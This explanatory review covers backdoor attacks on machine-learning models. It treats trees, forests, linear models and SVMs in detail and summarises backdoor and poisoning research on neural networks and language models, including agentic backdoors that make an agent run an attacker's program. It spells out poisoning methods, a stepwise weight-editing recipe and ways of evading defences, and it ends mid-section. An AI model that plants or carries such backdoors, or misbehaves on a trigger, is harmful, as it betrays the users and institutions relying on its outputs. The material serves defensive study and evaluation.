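# Backdoor attacks on decision trees and other non-neural machine learning models

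## What a backdoor is and which models are in question

A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort inputs into classes, such as loan applications into "approve" and "refuse". A backdoor, or Trojan, is a hidden rule in such a model that makes it respond to a particular pattern in the input, the trigger, by giving an answer the attacker chose in advance, the target class. On ordinary inputs, the model works as its owner expects. Most research on backdoors, starting with the BadNets attack of 2017, concerns neural networks. Decision trees, random forests, boosted trees, linear classifiers and kernel methods reach their answers differently, so this research does not settle whether the attack carries over to them.

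*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the danger with a bank that pays an outside company to train its loan classifier. The model takes a customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. Suppose the company plants a rule that approves any application whose requested amount ends in a certain pattern of digits. An applicant who asks for 20,137 instead of 20,000 then gets the loan regardless of the income stated, and the company can sell knowledge of the pattern. When the bank tests the model on past applications held back from training, it will find the accuracy it paid for, because almost none of those applications contains the pattern.

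The trigger therefore has to be rare in normal use. The documentation of TrojAI, a software toolkit for research on Trojans, adds that the attacker should be able to produce the trigger at will, or at least know when it will appear.

### Evasion and ordinary poisoning

Evasion attacks look similar to backdoor attacks, but the attacker leaves training alone and alters only the input to a finished model. An applicant who discovers by trial and error that a different job title changes the decision has evaded the model, using a weakness that was already there. A backdoor attacker creates the weakness before using it. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), notes that backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that need control over both the training data and the test input.

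The other related attack is availability poisoning, which corrupts training data to make a model worse at everything. Its simplest form is label flipping, in which the attacker mislabels some training examples. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, tested label flipping and a backdoor attack on the same models, using 8,000 images of handwritten digits. Flipping 20% of the labels cut the accuracy of logistic regression from 90.05% to 83.00%, while backdooring 20% of the images left it at 89.80%. The random forest's accuracy barely changed, falling from 94.75% to 94.00% with label flipping and 94.25% with the backdoor. A fall in accuracy is therefore a usable sign of label flipping in the logistic regression model but a poor one in the random forest.

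### How a backdoor gets in, and who could put it there

One way to plant a backdoor is to alter the training data. In the basic version, the attacker takes some training rows, writes the trigger values into them, changes their labels to the target class and puts them back. The victim then trains the model as usual. A decision tree, for instance, can learn to split on the trigger values. This is called a dirty-label attack because the altered rows have wrong labels.

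In a clean-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger only to examples that already belong to the target class, so the labels stay correct. Kirci and Gursoy (2025), in *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, explain the trade-off with a hate-speech filter. Anyone who inspects the data may notice an abusive tweet labeled "no hate speech", and a clean-label attack avoids such wrong labels. But it is also harder to carry out. The altered example already looks like its class, so the model is less likely to learn to rely on the trigger, and Vassilev and colleagues note that such attacks typically need more poisoned samples.

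Some attackers cannot choose the labels on the training data they poison. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how security companies collect training files from platforms where anyone can submit a program. Training a detector takes tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files, too many to vet by hand. The labels come from existing antivirus engines, which the attacker does not control. The attacker therefore submits harmless programs that contain the trigger, waits for the engines to correctly label them harmless, and later releases malware with the same trigger.

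Vassilev and colleagues call poisoning difficult to mount in the real world, but they list a few documented cases. In one, someone submitted many near-copies of a ransomware family to the file-scanning service VirusTotal and caused it to misclassify that family. This poisoning did not plant a backdoor, but a backdoor attack could use the same route.

The second route is to edit the finished model. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (2021) presents EKiML, a tool that supports both routes for decision trees and random forests. It can add training examples step by step until the model learns the hidden rule, or it can change the saved tree structure directly. Editing requires access to the model file but no influence over the training data. A dishonest supplier has that access, and so does anyone who can tamper with the file while a vendor stores it or sends it to the customer. *CatBack*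 (2025), a paper on backdoors in tabular data (data in rows and columns), lists another variant in which the attacker modifies the training code to insert the trigger. A company that trains models for others could use any of these methods.

Whether a supplier could plant a backdoor depends on the industry. Severi and colleagues argue that security companies are cautious and mostly keep control of their own training software, so their weak point is the data. Financial firms rely more on outside suppliers. In a survey of 118 British financial firms, third parties supplied a third of all AI uses, up from 17% in 2022, as Finextra reported in *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

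Attackers also differ in what they know. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, call an attacker white-box if they have full access to the model, training procedure and data, and black-box if they can do little more than submit inputs or leave doctored material where someone may collect it for training. Everything in between is grey-box. For example, *Backdoor Attacks on Transformers for Tabular Data* (Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues, 2023) assumes a grey-box attacker who can read and alter the training data but does not know what kind of model the victim will train. Goldwasser and colleagues instead use "black-box" and "white-box" to describe how much of the model an inspector may examine.

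### How the models reach a decision

A decision tree sends an input through a series of yes-or-no tests on single features. For example, it might test whether income is above 30,000 and, if so, whether debt is below 5,000. The input ends in a leaf, which holds the answer. During training, an algorithm chooses each test so that the two groups of examples it produces are as uniform in class as possible. A common measure is Gini impurity, 1 − Σ pₖ², where pₖ is the share of class k in a group. It is zero when the whole group belongs to one class.

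A random forest consists of many such trees. Each tree trains on its own random sample of the rows, and each test uses only a random subset of the features, so the trees differ. The forest outputs the trees' majority vote or, in some implementations, the average of their class probabilities.

Gradient-boosted trees come one after another. Each leaf holds a number instead of a class, and training fits every new tree to the errors that the earlier trees left. For an input x the model adds up

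F(x) = F₀ + η · (h₁(x) + h₂(x) + … + h_M(x)),

where F₀ is a starting value, hₘ(x) is the number from tree m and η is a small step size. In a two-class problem a high total means one class and a low total the other. XGBoost and LightGBM are the common implementations.

A linear classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds a constant:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b.

A positive score means one class and a negative score the other. Logistic regression and the linear support vector machine (SVM) both work this way. Training a logistic regression model chooses weights that make the training labels as probable as possible, while training an SVM chooses weights that give the boundary a wide margin on both sides. Both usually include regularisation, a penalty on large weights that keeps the model simple.

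A kernel SVM can draw curved boundaries. It keeps some of the training examples, the support vectors, and compares each new input with them:

s(x) = b + Σ αᵢ yᵢ K(xᵢ, x).

Here xᵢ is a stored example, yᵢ is its label (+1 or −1), αᵢ is its weight, and K measures the similarity between two inputs. A popular choice is K(x, z) = exp(−γ‖x − z‖²), which equals 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 with distance. A larger γ makes K fall faster, so each stored example's influence is more local.

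All of these models are shallow, meaning that they have at most one layer of features between input and output. A linear classifier has no such layer because it weights the raw inputs directly. In a kernel SVM, the layer consists of the similarities to the stored examples. In a tree or an ensemble of trees, it consists of the leaves where the input lands, and the model only adds up or counts what those leaves hold. (A tree can still be deep in the sense of applying many tests in sequence.) A deep neural network instead computes features from other features over several layers. A neural network with a single hidden layer is also shallow by this definition, so "shallow" does not mean exactly the same as "non-neural".

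These models are still in common use. Pleiter and colleagues wrote in 2023 that boosted trees were still more prevalent than neural networks for tabular data, and that financial firms often preferred decision trees because regulators want decisions that people can interpret. Fraud screening uses similar data, in tables of transactions. EMBER, a public malware-detection dataset drawn from 1.1 million Windows programs, came with a LightGBM model as its reference detector, and Severi and colleagues attacked that model. More recent figures are less specific about trees but also suggest that these models remain common. Vassilev and colleagues found in 2025 that most industrial AI applications were still predictive rather than generative. In the British survey, which the Bank of England published as *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), 75% of firms used AI, but foundation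 models, which are large and general-purpose, accounted for only 17% of the uses.

### Measuring an attack

Three numbers describe most experiments. Here, f is the model, t is the target class, T(x) is the input x with the trigger added, and # means "the number of".

Poisoning rate = # poisoned training examples / # training examples

Clean accuracy = # test inputs with f(x) = y / # test inputs, where y is the correct label and no input carries the trigger

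Attack success rate = # test inputs with y ≠ t and f(T(x)) = t / # test inputs with y ≠ t

Clean accuracy means little without the accuracy of an unpoisoned model beside it, since the attacker wants the two to match.

Papers calculate the poisoning rate in slightly different ways. Pleiter and colleagues divide the number of poisoned rows by the size of the original dataset, while *NT-ML* (2025), a paper on a defence for image classifiers, includes the poisoned samples in the total. If an attacker adds 100 rows to 1,000, the first method gives 10% and the second 9.1%. The difference is negligible at the low rates used in most attacks.

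The condition y ≠ t in the success rate, which Khan and Abusaqer apply, matters more. Without it, inputs that already belong to the target class count as successes, and in a two-class problem with equal classes even a useless trigger would score about 50% on an accurate model. Severi and colleagues narrow the test set further, to malware that the unpoisoned detector had caught, and report the share that the backdoored detector still catches, so a low number means a strong attack.

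### The trigger-only baseline

Even a correctly computed success rate can be misleading. Suppose the trigger in the loan example were an income of 900,000. An unpoisoned model would approve nearly every application with that income, perhaps 95% of them, so a success rate of 98% after poisoning would show very little about the backdoor's effect.

The remedy is to train a second model on clean data and give it the same triggered inputs. Its success rate is the trigger-only baseline. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, proposed reporting the difference:

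ASRD = | ASR(poisoned model) − ASR(clean model) |,

where ASR is the attack success rate. They tested language models on attacks that use a writing style or a sentence structure as the trigger, and some of the results are embarrassing for the attacks. When the trigger was a poetic style, a hate-speech classifier gave the target class for 90.04% of the rewritten texts after poisoning, and for 88.55% without any poisoning at all. The backdoor accounted for about a point and a half. A sentence-structure trigger did better on film reviews, with 98.18% against 25.46%, and a plain BadNets-style trigger better still, with 100% against 8.92%. Shen and colleagues trace the high baselines to two causes. Rewriting produced odd sentences unlike anything in the training data, and sometimes it changed the meaning, so that the target class had become the right answer.

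Image models show the same effect when the attacker designs the trigger to push images towards the target class even without poisoning. In *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers* (2024), such triggers succeeded 41% to 76% of the time against a clean classifier, depending on the network that generated them. Poisoning 1% of the training data raised the success rate to between 82% and 97%, so the backdoor accounted for only part of it.

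Testing the trigger on an unpoisoned model is especially important for tabular data and malware features, because attackers there often put the trigger on the features that most influence the decision. The trigger alone can even push a model away from the label the attacker wants. Severi and colleagues found that an unpoisoned neural network often misclassified almost all harmless files once they carried the trigger, which suggests that the trigger itself pushed the network towards "malicious" rather than the "harmless" label the attack aimed for.

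## What is known about backdoors in neural networks

### BadNets

Research on backdoors in neural networks began with images. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a small network on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. When trained without poisoned data, it classified 99.5% of the test digits correctly. The trigger was either one bright pixel or a small bright pattern in the bottom right corner, which is always dark in the original images. Gu and colleagues used a dirty-label attack, adding copies of some training images with the trigger to the original training set.

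The single-pixel experiments covered all 90 ways of turning one digit into another. In every case, at least 99.91% of the triggered test images got the attacker's label, and the error on clean images rose by at most 0.17 percentage points. The attack still worked when poisoned images made up only 10% of the training data. A harder version, in which the trigger had to turn each digit into the next one up, also worked more than 99% of the time, even though the network had to recognise the digit as well as the trigger.

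The second task was to detect American stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The trigger was a sticker the size of a Post-it note, showing a yellow square, a bomb or a flower. Depending on the sticker, the poisoned networks classified 90.3% to 94.2% of the triggered stop signs as speed-limit signs. Their average accuracy on clean signs was 87.1% to 90.2%, against 90.0% for the unpoisoned network. In another version of the attack, any wrong answer counted as a success. Gu and colleagues found that the sticker alone did little damage in this version, since an unpoisoned network classified 82.0% of the triggered signs correctly, against 1.3% for the poisoned one.

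They give no poisoning rate for the traffic signs. In *Fine-Pruning*, Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) repeated the version of the attack in which any wrong answer counts as a success. They added a poisoned copy of every training image, so half of the data was poisoned.

### How little poison is enough

Later attacks needed far less poisoned data. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) added 250 mislabelled images (about 0.5%) to CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small training photographs in ten classes. The success rate ranged from 74.2% to 99.8% across the triggers in their main results.

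For language models, the success of a backdoor attack depends more on the number of poisoned documents than on their percentage of the training data. These models are transformers, a type of neural network that a later section compares with XGBoost on tables. They are first pretrained to predict text from the web. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters for *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, an experiment by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. The larger models were trained on proportionally more text, as is usual. Each poisoned document consisted of an ordinary passage, the trigger and then random gibberish, and the attack succeeded if the model produced gibberish after the trigger.

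The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest model was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest one's. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 barely changed the success rate for a given number of poisoned ones.

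This makes poisoning rates hard to compare across kinds of model. In the set of 8,000 digit images that Khan and Abusaqer used, 250 examples would be about 3%. Poisoning 3% of a small table may therefore involve no more examples than poisoning 0.0002% of a language model's training data.

The figure of 250 is also for a very simple behaviour. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor more useful to an attacker, meant to make an agent download and run the attacker's program. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, then turned them into agents that run commands on a user's computer. Most of the successful poison consisted of ordinary-looking technical documents, such as a note about a software update, that stated the backdoor's rule as a fact.

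When the trigger was a file path containing the word "anthropic" and the poisoning rate was 0.1%, the attack succeeded on 92.7% of prompts for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. Hu and colleagues counted a prompt as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 tries, a measure that favors the attacker. Unpoisoned models given the trigger never issued the command. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the success rate for the largest model was only 10.5%. With that trigger and 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times the number in the gibberish experiment, the success rate was 1.4% in a single training run. The number of documents an attacker needs seems to depend heavily on what the backdoor has to do and on how much training follows.

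Mixing clean data into poisoned training data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on examples of cheating at programming tasks, each with an instruction saying that passing the grading script was the only goal. When trained on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers about 7% of the time under that instruction, roughly as often as before fine-tuning. When the cheating examples made up 20% of a mixture with clean ones, the rate rose to 16%.

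Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with a simple regression model. If every training example contains both the task and the trigger, the data do not show which one goes with the bad behaviour, and regularisation leads the model to tie it to the task. If the data also include clean examples without the trigger, the model ties the behaviour to the trigger. They also found the effect in a digit classifier. Because the explanation uses regression, it could plausibly apply to linear classifiers.

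### Whether further training removes it

Backdoors often, but not always, survive further training on clean data. Gu and colleagues took a backdoored network trained on American traffic signs and retrained its last layers on clean Swedish ones. The backdoor survived in a weaker form. The retrained network's accuracy was 74.9% on clean Swedish signs and 61.6% on triggered ones, compared with 72.7% and 70.2% for a network retrained from a clean American one.

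Liu and colleagues explain why a backdoor can survive fine-tuning on clean data. Fine-tuning changes a neuron's weights only if the training data activates that neuron. Some neurons respond to the trigger but not to clean inputs, so clean data doesn't change their weights. This explanation doesn't cover every case, because when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a face-recognition network on clean images, the attack's success rate fell from 100% to zero.

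In language models, Souly and colleagues found that further pretraining on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the output from English to German. By contrast, later training on clean data barely affected the backdoor that Hu and colleagues planted. In their largest model, the file-path trigger's success rate was 92.0% after the agent had learned from example conversations, 91.3% after training on human preferences and 92.7% after reinforcement learning on command-line tasks.

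### Editing the weights

An attacker who has the trained network can insert a backdoor without poisoning the training data. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2022) did this in *Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* by changing the weights directly. Their method needs a small sample of similar data, but not the original training set. For a network of fully connected layers, the method works roughly as follows.

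1. Switch off each neuron in turn and look for those whose loss does not reduce accuracy. About 100 examples are enough for this.
2. Among these, pick the neurons whose output differs most between clean and triggered inputs.
3. Increase the weights leading into them until their outputs for clean and triggered inputs hardly overlap.
4. Adjust the neurons' constant terms so that they stay close to zero on clean inputs. This protects the backdoor, because fine-tuning then leaves the edited weights alone.
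5. Increase the weights that lead from these neurons to the target class.

In image networks, the attacker can also replace a few of the early pattern detectors with copies of the trigger. Across four image datasets, this attack succeeded at least 96% of the time, and the edited networks lost at most about 3% of their accuracy. Hong and colleagues argue that no complete defence is possible, because an attacker who knows the defence can adapt the edits to it.

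### Spectral Signatures

Three early defences come up again in the later cases, and each depends on something that neural networks have and trees lack. Spectral Signatures, by Tran and colleagues, is for a defender who has the training data but does not know which examples are poisoned. It uses the network's activations, the numbers its neurons output for a given input. The activations in a late layer form a list R(x), which is the network's representation of the input x.

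1. Train the network on the suspect data.
2. For each class, compute R(x) for every example with that label and subtract the class average R̄.
3. Find the direction v in which the resulting vectors vary most (their top singular vector).
4. Give each example the score τ(x) = ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples expected, and retrain from scratch.

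Suppose an attacker adds images of planes that contain the trigger and labels them "bird", so that the bird class contains two groups. Because the trigger predicts the label so well, training amplifies its signal, and the planes end up far from the real birds in activation space. Tran and colleagues prove that the method can separate the groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² limits the spread within each group. This threshold rises from 120σ² at a 5% share to 600σ² at 1%, so the condition is harder to meet when the poison is rarer.

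On CIFAR-10 the method often removed every poisoned image. In the worst of the main results it missed 57 out of 250, but retraining still cut the attack's success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, close to the trigger-only baseline of 1.2%. The method fails if the poisoned examples do not stand out. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019) describes an attack that uses neither wrong labels nor visible triggers in the training data. The defence could flag 135 of 800 images, 100 of them poisoned, but for most pairs of classes it caught no poisoned images.

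Tran and colleagues also ran the calculation on the raw pixels, where the signal was too weak to detect. This is a problem for linear classifiers, which have only their raw inputs, and for decision trees, which have no layer of activations. A defender could try using the leaves that an input reaches instead, but the results on CIFAR-10 give no reason to assume that leaves would amplify the trigger as a neural network's activations do.

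### Neural Cleanse

A bank that buys a finished model may never see the training data. In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019) try to reconstruct the trigger from the model itself, using a set of clean examples. They assume that a backdoor makes a small change enough to push any input into the target class.

For each class t, the method looks for a pattern Δ and a mask m, which sets how strongly the pattern covers each pixel:

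x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

It chooses them to minimise

loss(t, f(x′)) + λ|m|

over the clean images. The first term is small when the model assigns the altered images to t, and the second is small when the mask covers little of the image. The method adjusts λ so that more than 99% of the images end up in t. The result is one candidate trigger per class, and a backdoor shows up as a candidate that is much smaller than the rest. To decide what counts as much smaller, Wang and colleagues use

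anomaly index = |size − median size| / (1.4826 × MAD),

where MAD is the median distance of the sizes from their median. A small candidate with an index above 2 marks its class as suspect.

The method gave all six backdoored image models scores above 3 and all the clean ones scores below 2. But on one face-recognition model with 1,283 classes, it also flagged 23 classes that the backdoor did not target. And it stopped working on 32-by-32-pixel traffic sign images once the trigger was larger than 14 by 14 pixels.

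The reconstructed trigger can then help repair the model. Wang and colleagues added it to some clean images, kept the correct labels and briefly trained the model on them. This cut the attack's success rate to 6.7% or less in every case. Training on clean images alone left the rate above 93% for the four models with BadNets-style backdoors.

The search needs gradients, which measure how the loss would change if a pixel changed slightly. A decision tree's output stays the same until a feature crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide the search. Logistic regression and SVMs with a smooth kernel have usable gradients.

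The anomaly index has a separate problem with two-class models. Two sizes are always equally far from their median, so the index is 1/1.4826, or about 0.67, and can never reach 2. Fraud screening, malware detection and loan approval are usually two-class problems.

### Fine-Pruning

Liu and colleagues try to remove whatever the network does not need, without searching for the trigger. The defender runs clean examples through the network, records the average activation of each neuron in a late layer, and deletes neurons starting with the least active. The defender stops when accuracy on clean data has dropped too far, by 4% in their experiments, and then fine-tunes the remaining network on clean data.

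Pruning alone works against ordinary backdoors, but an attacker can prepare for it by pruning the network first, training the backdoor into the remaining neurons and then restoring the deleted ones as decoys. A defender who prunes this network removes the decoys and leaves the backdoor. But fine-tuning can still weaken the backdoor, because it shares its neurons with the normal task. The table gives the success rates for both kinds of attack.

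| Task | Attack | No defence | Fine-tuning only | Pruning and fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | ordinary | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Faces | prepared for pruning | 99.8% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | ordinary | 77.0% | 43.5% | 2.0% |
| Spoken digits | prepared for pruning | 78.0% | 52.0% | 0% |
| Traffic signs | ordinary | 99.1% | 92.1% | 28.8% |
| Traffic signs | prepared for pruning | 89.9% | 41.9% | 36.6% |

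The combination reduced clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. The attack success rates for traffic signs stay high partly because any wrong answer counts as a success. Wang and colleagues, however, found that the method quickly ruined the accuracy of their own traffic-sign model, and in the intrusion-detection experiments described later, it could not clean a multilayer perceptron (a plain network of fully connected layers) at all.

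Fine-Pruning requires neurons that the defender can switch off one by one and weights that further training can adjust, and a decision tree has neither. A defender could instead cut the branches that clean data rarely reaches. But standard tree training fixes each split once and doesn't revisit it, so there is no fine-tuning step to repair the damage from pruning or to remove a backdoor that uses the same branches as the normal task.

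## A white square on digit images: logistic regression, linear SVM and random forest

The BadNets recipe works on simple models with almost no changes. Khan and Abusaqer applied it to logistic regression, a linear SVM and a random forest of 100 trees. They used 8,000 training and 2,000 test images from each of MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of clothes in the same format, also in ten classes. They represented each image as a row of 784 pixel values between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

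The trigger was a white 3-by-3-pixel square in the bottom right corner. Khan and Abusaqer stamped it on randomly chosen training images from the other nine classes and relabelled them as class 0 (the digit zero in MNIST, T-shirts in Fashion-MNIST). They used poisoning rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, or 400, 800 and 1,600 images.

| Images | Model | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy at 5 / 10 / 20% | Attack success at 5 / 10 / 20% |
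|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | logistic regression | 90.05% | 90.10 / 89.80 / 89.80% | 98.56 / 98.89 / 98.84% |
| MNIST | linear SVM | 84.00% | 83.30 / 84.15 / 82.85% | 99.61 / 99.56 / 99.56% |
| MNIST | random forest | 94.75% | 94.80 / 94.45 / 94.25% | 100 / 100 / 100% |
| Fashion-MNIST | logistic regression | 82.95% | 82.30 / 82.50 / 82.00% | 96.67 / 98.83 / 98.67% |
| Fashion-MNIST | linear SVM | 76.65% | 76.15 / 76.40 / 73.35% | 99.28 / 99.50 / 99.39% |
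| Fashion-MNIST | random forest | 84.55% | 84.55 / 83.85 / 84.45% | 99.22 / 100 / 100% |

The attack worked on every model and was nearly as effective with 400 poisoned images as with 1,600. Clean accuracy was a poor way to detect it, because only the linear SVM on Fashion-MNIST lost more than about a point, and with 2,000 test images a change of a point or less can easily be chance. Counting the labels would have helped a defender more, since class 0 normally has about 800 of the 8,000 images and had about 2,400 at the 20% poisoning rate.

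### How a tree learns the square

Suppose that 550 training images reach the same node, a point where the tree applies a test. Of these, 500 are clean images of class A, and 50 are images of class A with the square added and the label changed to B. The Gini impurity of the node is

1 − (500/550)² − (50/550)² ≈ 0.165.

Apart from the square, the two groups look alike, so an ordinary pixel will hardly separate them. A corner pixel separates them perfectly, because it is black in the 500 clean images and white in the 50 triggered ones. Splitting on the test "is this pixel brighter than 0.5?" gives two groups with a single label each, so the impurity drops to zero. No other test can do better, and the training algorithm will use this one if it is available. Any input of this kind with a white corner then gets the label B.

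Most implementations let the user set a minimum number of training examples per leaf, which can block the split. If the minimum is 51 or more, the algorithm can't make the split, because the triggered side would have only 50 images. A different threshold wouldn't help, because the pixel has only two values in this group. If no other permitted test isolates the triggered images, the node becomes a leaf that predicts A, and the backdoor fails there.

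But a minimum leaf size prevents the tree from splitting off the triggered images only if it exceeds the number that reach the node together, and this number is larger higher up in the tree. In the 5% runs, all 400 start at the top. Splitting them off there lowers the impurity by about 0.04, whereas a test that divided ten equally large classes into two groups without error would lower it by 0.1. Preventing the split of triggered images at the top would take a minimum above 400, which would allow at most 19 leaves for a ten-class problem. Khan and Abusaqer report no such minimum, and the default in scikit-learn, the library they used, is one.

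### Why random features do not protect a forest

In a random forest, each test can use only a random subset of the features, so the trigger is often unavailable. The default in scikit-learn is the square root of the number of features, which is 28 of the 784 pixels. Assuming this default, the chance that at least one of the nine trigger pixels is among the 28 is

1 − (756/784) × (755/783) × … × (748/776) ≈ 0.28.

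The tree therefore can't split on the trigger at 72% of the nodes. But an image passes through many nodes on its way to a leaf. The chance that a trigger pixel is available for at least one split is about 81% over five nodes and 96% over ten.

The tree splits on a trigger pixel only if it reduces the impurity more than the other 27 pixels drawn at that node. Near the top of the tree, an ordinary pixel may reduce it more because it separates many images of many classes. Lower down, where a node holds only one or two classes and some triggered images, a trigger pixel often gives the best split. By default, the tree keeps splitting until every leaf is pure, so a node that mixes triggered images with clean ones of another class has to split again, with a new draw of 28 pixels.

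Some branches will still miss the trigger, because splits on other pixels may separate the triggered training images one by one before any split uses a corner pixel. Voting makes up for this. If each tree independently assigns a triggered image to class 0 with a probability of only 60%, more than half of the 100 trees will vote for class 0 about 97% of the time. Real trees are not fully independent, which weakens the effect, but class 0 can often win with less than half of the votes because the rest can be spread over nine other classes.

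Random feature subsets can help a defender find the trigger. In *2D-OOB*, Sun, Shen and Kwon (2024) train 1,000 trees, each on a random half of the features. For each pixel of each training image, they take the trees that used the pixel but did not train on the image, and score the pixel by how often those trees predict the image's label. Mainly trees that use trigger pixels can predict a poisoned image's false label, so those pixels should get high scores. In their experiments, the method located the triggers accurately.

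### Stable under wrong labels, open to the backdoor

The backdoor succeeded completely against the random forest, but the forest was also the most stable model when Khan and Abusaqer flipped labels at random. It never lost more than 0.75 points of accuracy on either dataset, while the two linear models lost up to about 7 points.

Both results follow from voting. When 20% of the labels are wrong, a fully grown tree memorises many of the errors, and perhaps a fifth of its leaves give a wrong answer. But each tree trains on a different sample and uses different splits, so a given test image ends up beside different training images in different trees. If the trees made no other mistakes, about 80 of the 100 would vote for the right class, and the other 20 would spread over the nine wrong classes, with about two votes each. In the backdoor attack, the wrongly labelled images are all labelled class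 0 and have the same nine white pixels. Trees that learn this trigger therefore make the same error on the same inputs, and their votes for class 0 accumulate.

The forest's stability thus depends on the errors being scattered. *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* (2026) tests the same three kinds of model and averages the results over three random seeds. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels lowered the forest's accuracy on MNIST by only 0.21%. A second attack used a helper model to find the examples it classified most confidently, then gave them wrong labels chosen by the attacker. This lowered the forest's accuracy by 13.68% on AG News, a collection of news articles in four topics.

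Forests do not always do best under label flipping, either. In *Robustness of Selected Learning Models under Label-Flipping Attack* (2025), the forest started out as the most accurate of the classic models, but its accuracy fell almost linearly until about 60% of the labels were wrong, and the SVM was more robust. *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning* (2022) also reports that forests lose more accuracy as the share of flipped labels rises. None of these tests included a trigger, and the digit experiment shows that robustness to label flipping is little evidence of robustness to backdoors.

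### What the square adds to a linear score

With ten classes, a linear classifier calculates one score per class and picks the highest:

s_c(x) = w_c · x + b_c.

If the corner of the image is black, the square changes nine pixels from 0 to 1. The score of class c becomes

s_c(T(x)) = s_c(x) + k_c,

where k_c is the sum of the nine corner weights for that class. This sum is the same for every image, whatever else the image shows. The backdoor works on an image if, for every other class c,

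k₀ − k_c > s_c(x) − s₀(x).

Training on the poisoned data raises the corner weights for class 0 and lowers them for the other classes. Clean digits are black in the corner, so the new weights don't affect them and clean accuracy doesn't change. On these digits, the square shifts the scores toward class 0 by a fixed amount, so a triggered image avoids being classified as 0 only if another class led class 0 by more than that amount. This would explain why the attack failed on 1% to 3% of triggered images with logistic regression but on none with the random forest on MNIST. In Fashion-MNIST, clothes can extend closer to the edge, and the square adds less where a corner pixel is already bright.

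Khan and Abusaqer standardised each pixel for the two linear models, subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, and this helps the attacker. A pixel that is white in 5% of the images and black in the rest has a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 0.22, so turning it white moves the standardised input by about 4.6 units instead of 1. If the pixel is white in 20% of the images, the step is only 2.5 units. A rarer trigger therefore produces a larger step, so the backdoor needs a smaller weight, which regularisation penalises less.

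Manoj and Blum (2021), in *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning*, explain more generally why a linear model has room for a trigger. They consider clean data that leave some directions of the input space unused, as digits do with the corners of the image. Let w* be weights that classify the clean data correctly, and let the trigger add a vector η that lies in an unused direction, at right angles to both the clean data and w*. Now take the weights w = w* + aη, for some number a:

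- For a clean input, w · x = w* · x, so nothing changes.
- For a triggered input, w · (x + η) = w* · x + a‖η‖².

If a is large enough and has the right sign, the model assigns every triggered input to the target class. A single linear model can therefore fit both the clean and the poisoned examples, so training that only minimizes errors does not favor the clean solution.

Manoj and Blum prove that such training produces the backdoor with high probability once there are enough poisoned examples. The number needed depends on the complexity of the model and the success rate the attacker wants, but not on the amount of clean data, so the poisoning rate can shrink towards zero as the clean dataset grows, much as Souly and colleagues found for language models. If the input has enough unused dimensions, a random vector works as the trigger, and the attacker doesn't need to know which directions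 are unused. The proof assumes that some linear rule classifies all clean data correctly. Accuracies of 77% to 90% suggest that this isn't true of these images, so the theorem explains the mechanism but doesn't guarantee the result.

### Fewer poisoned examples, and a neuron for comparison

The lowest rate in the digit experiment still meant 400 poisoned images, and there was no neural network to compare with. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, cover some of this ground. They compare a linear classifier with a single neuron that has an additional squared term:

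f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c.

The attacker adds a pattern v, multiplied by a strength α, to a share π of one class and changes the labels of those examples. In the linear model, the poisoned examples tilt the weights towards the trigger by an amount proportional to πα. The trigger also moves an input a distance α in that direction, so the input's score shifts in proportion to πα². In the neuron, the direction u is assumed to match the trigger, which idealises what a network learns, and the squared term raises the shift to the order of πα⁴. To get the same shift with 100 times fewer poisoned examples, the attacker needs a trigger ten times as strong against the linear model, but only about three times as strong against the neuron.

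The table gives the success rates of attacks on classifiers that tell the digits 3 and 8 apart. Seddik and Seddik measure the poisoning rate π as a fraction of one of two equal-sized classes. The table measures it as a fraction of both classes together, so its rates are half of theirs.

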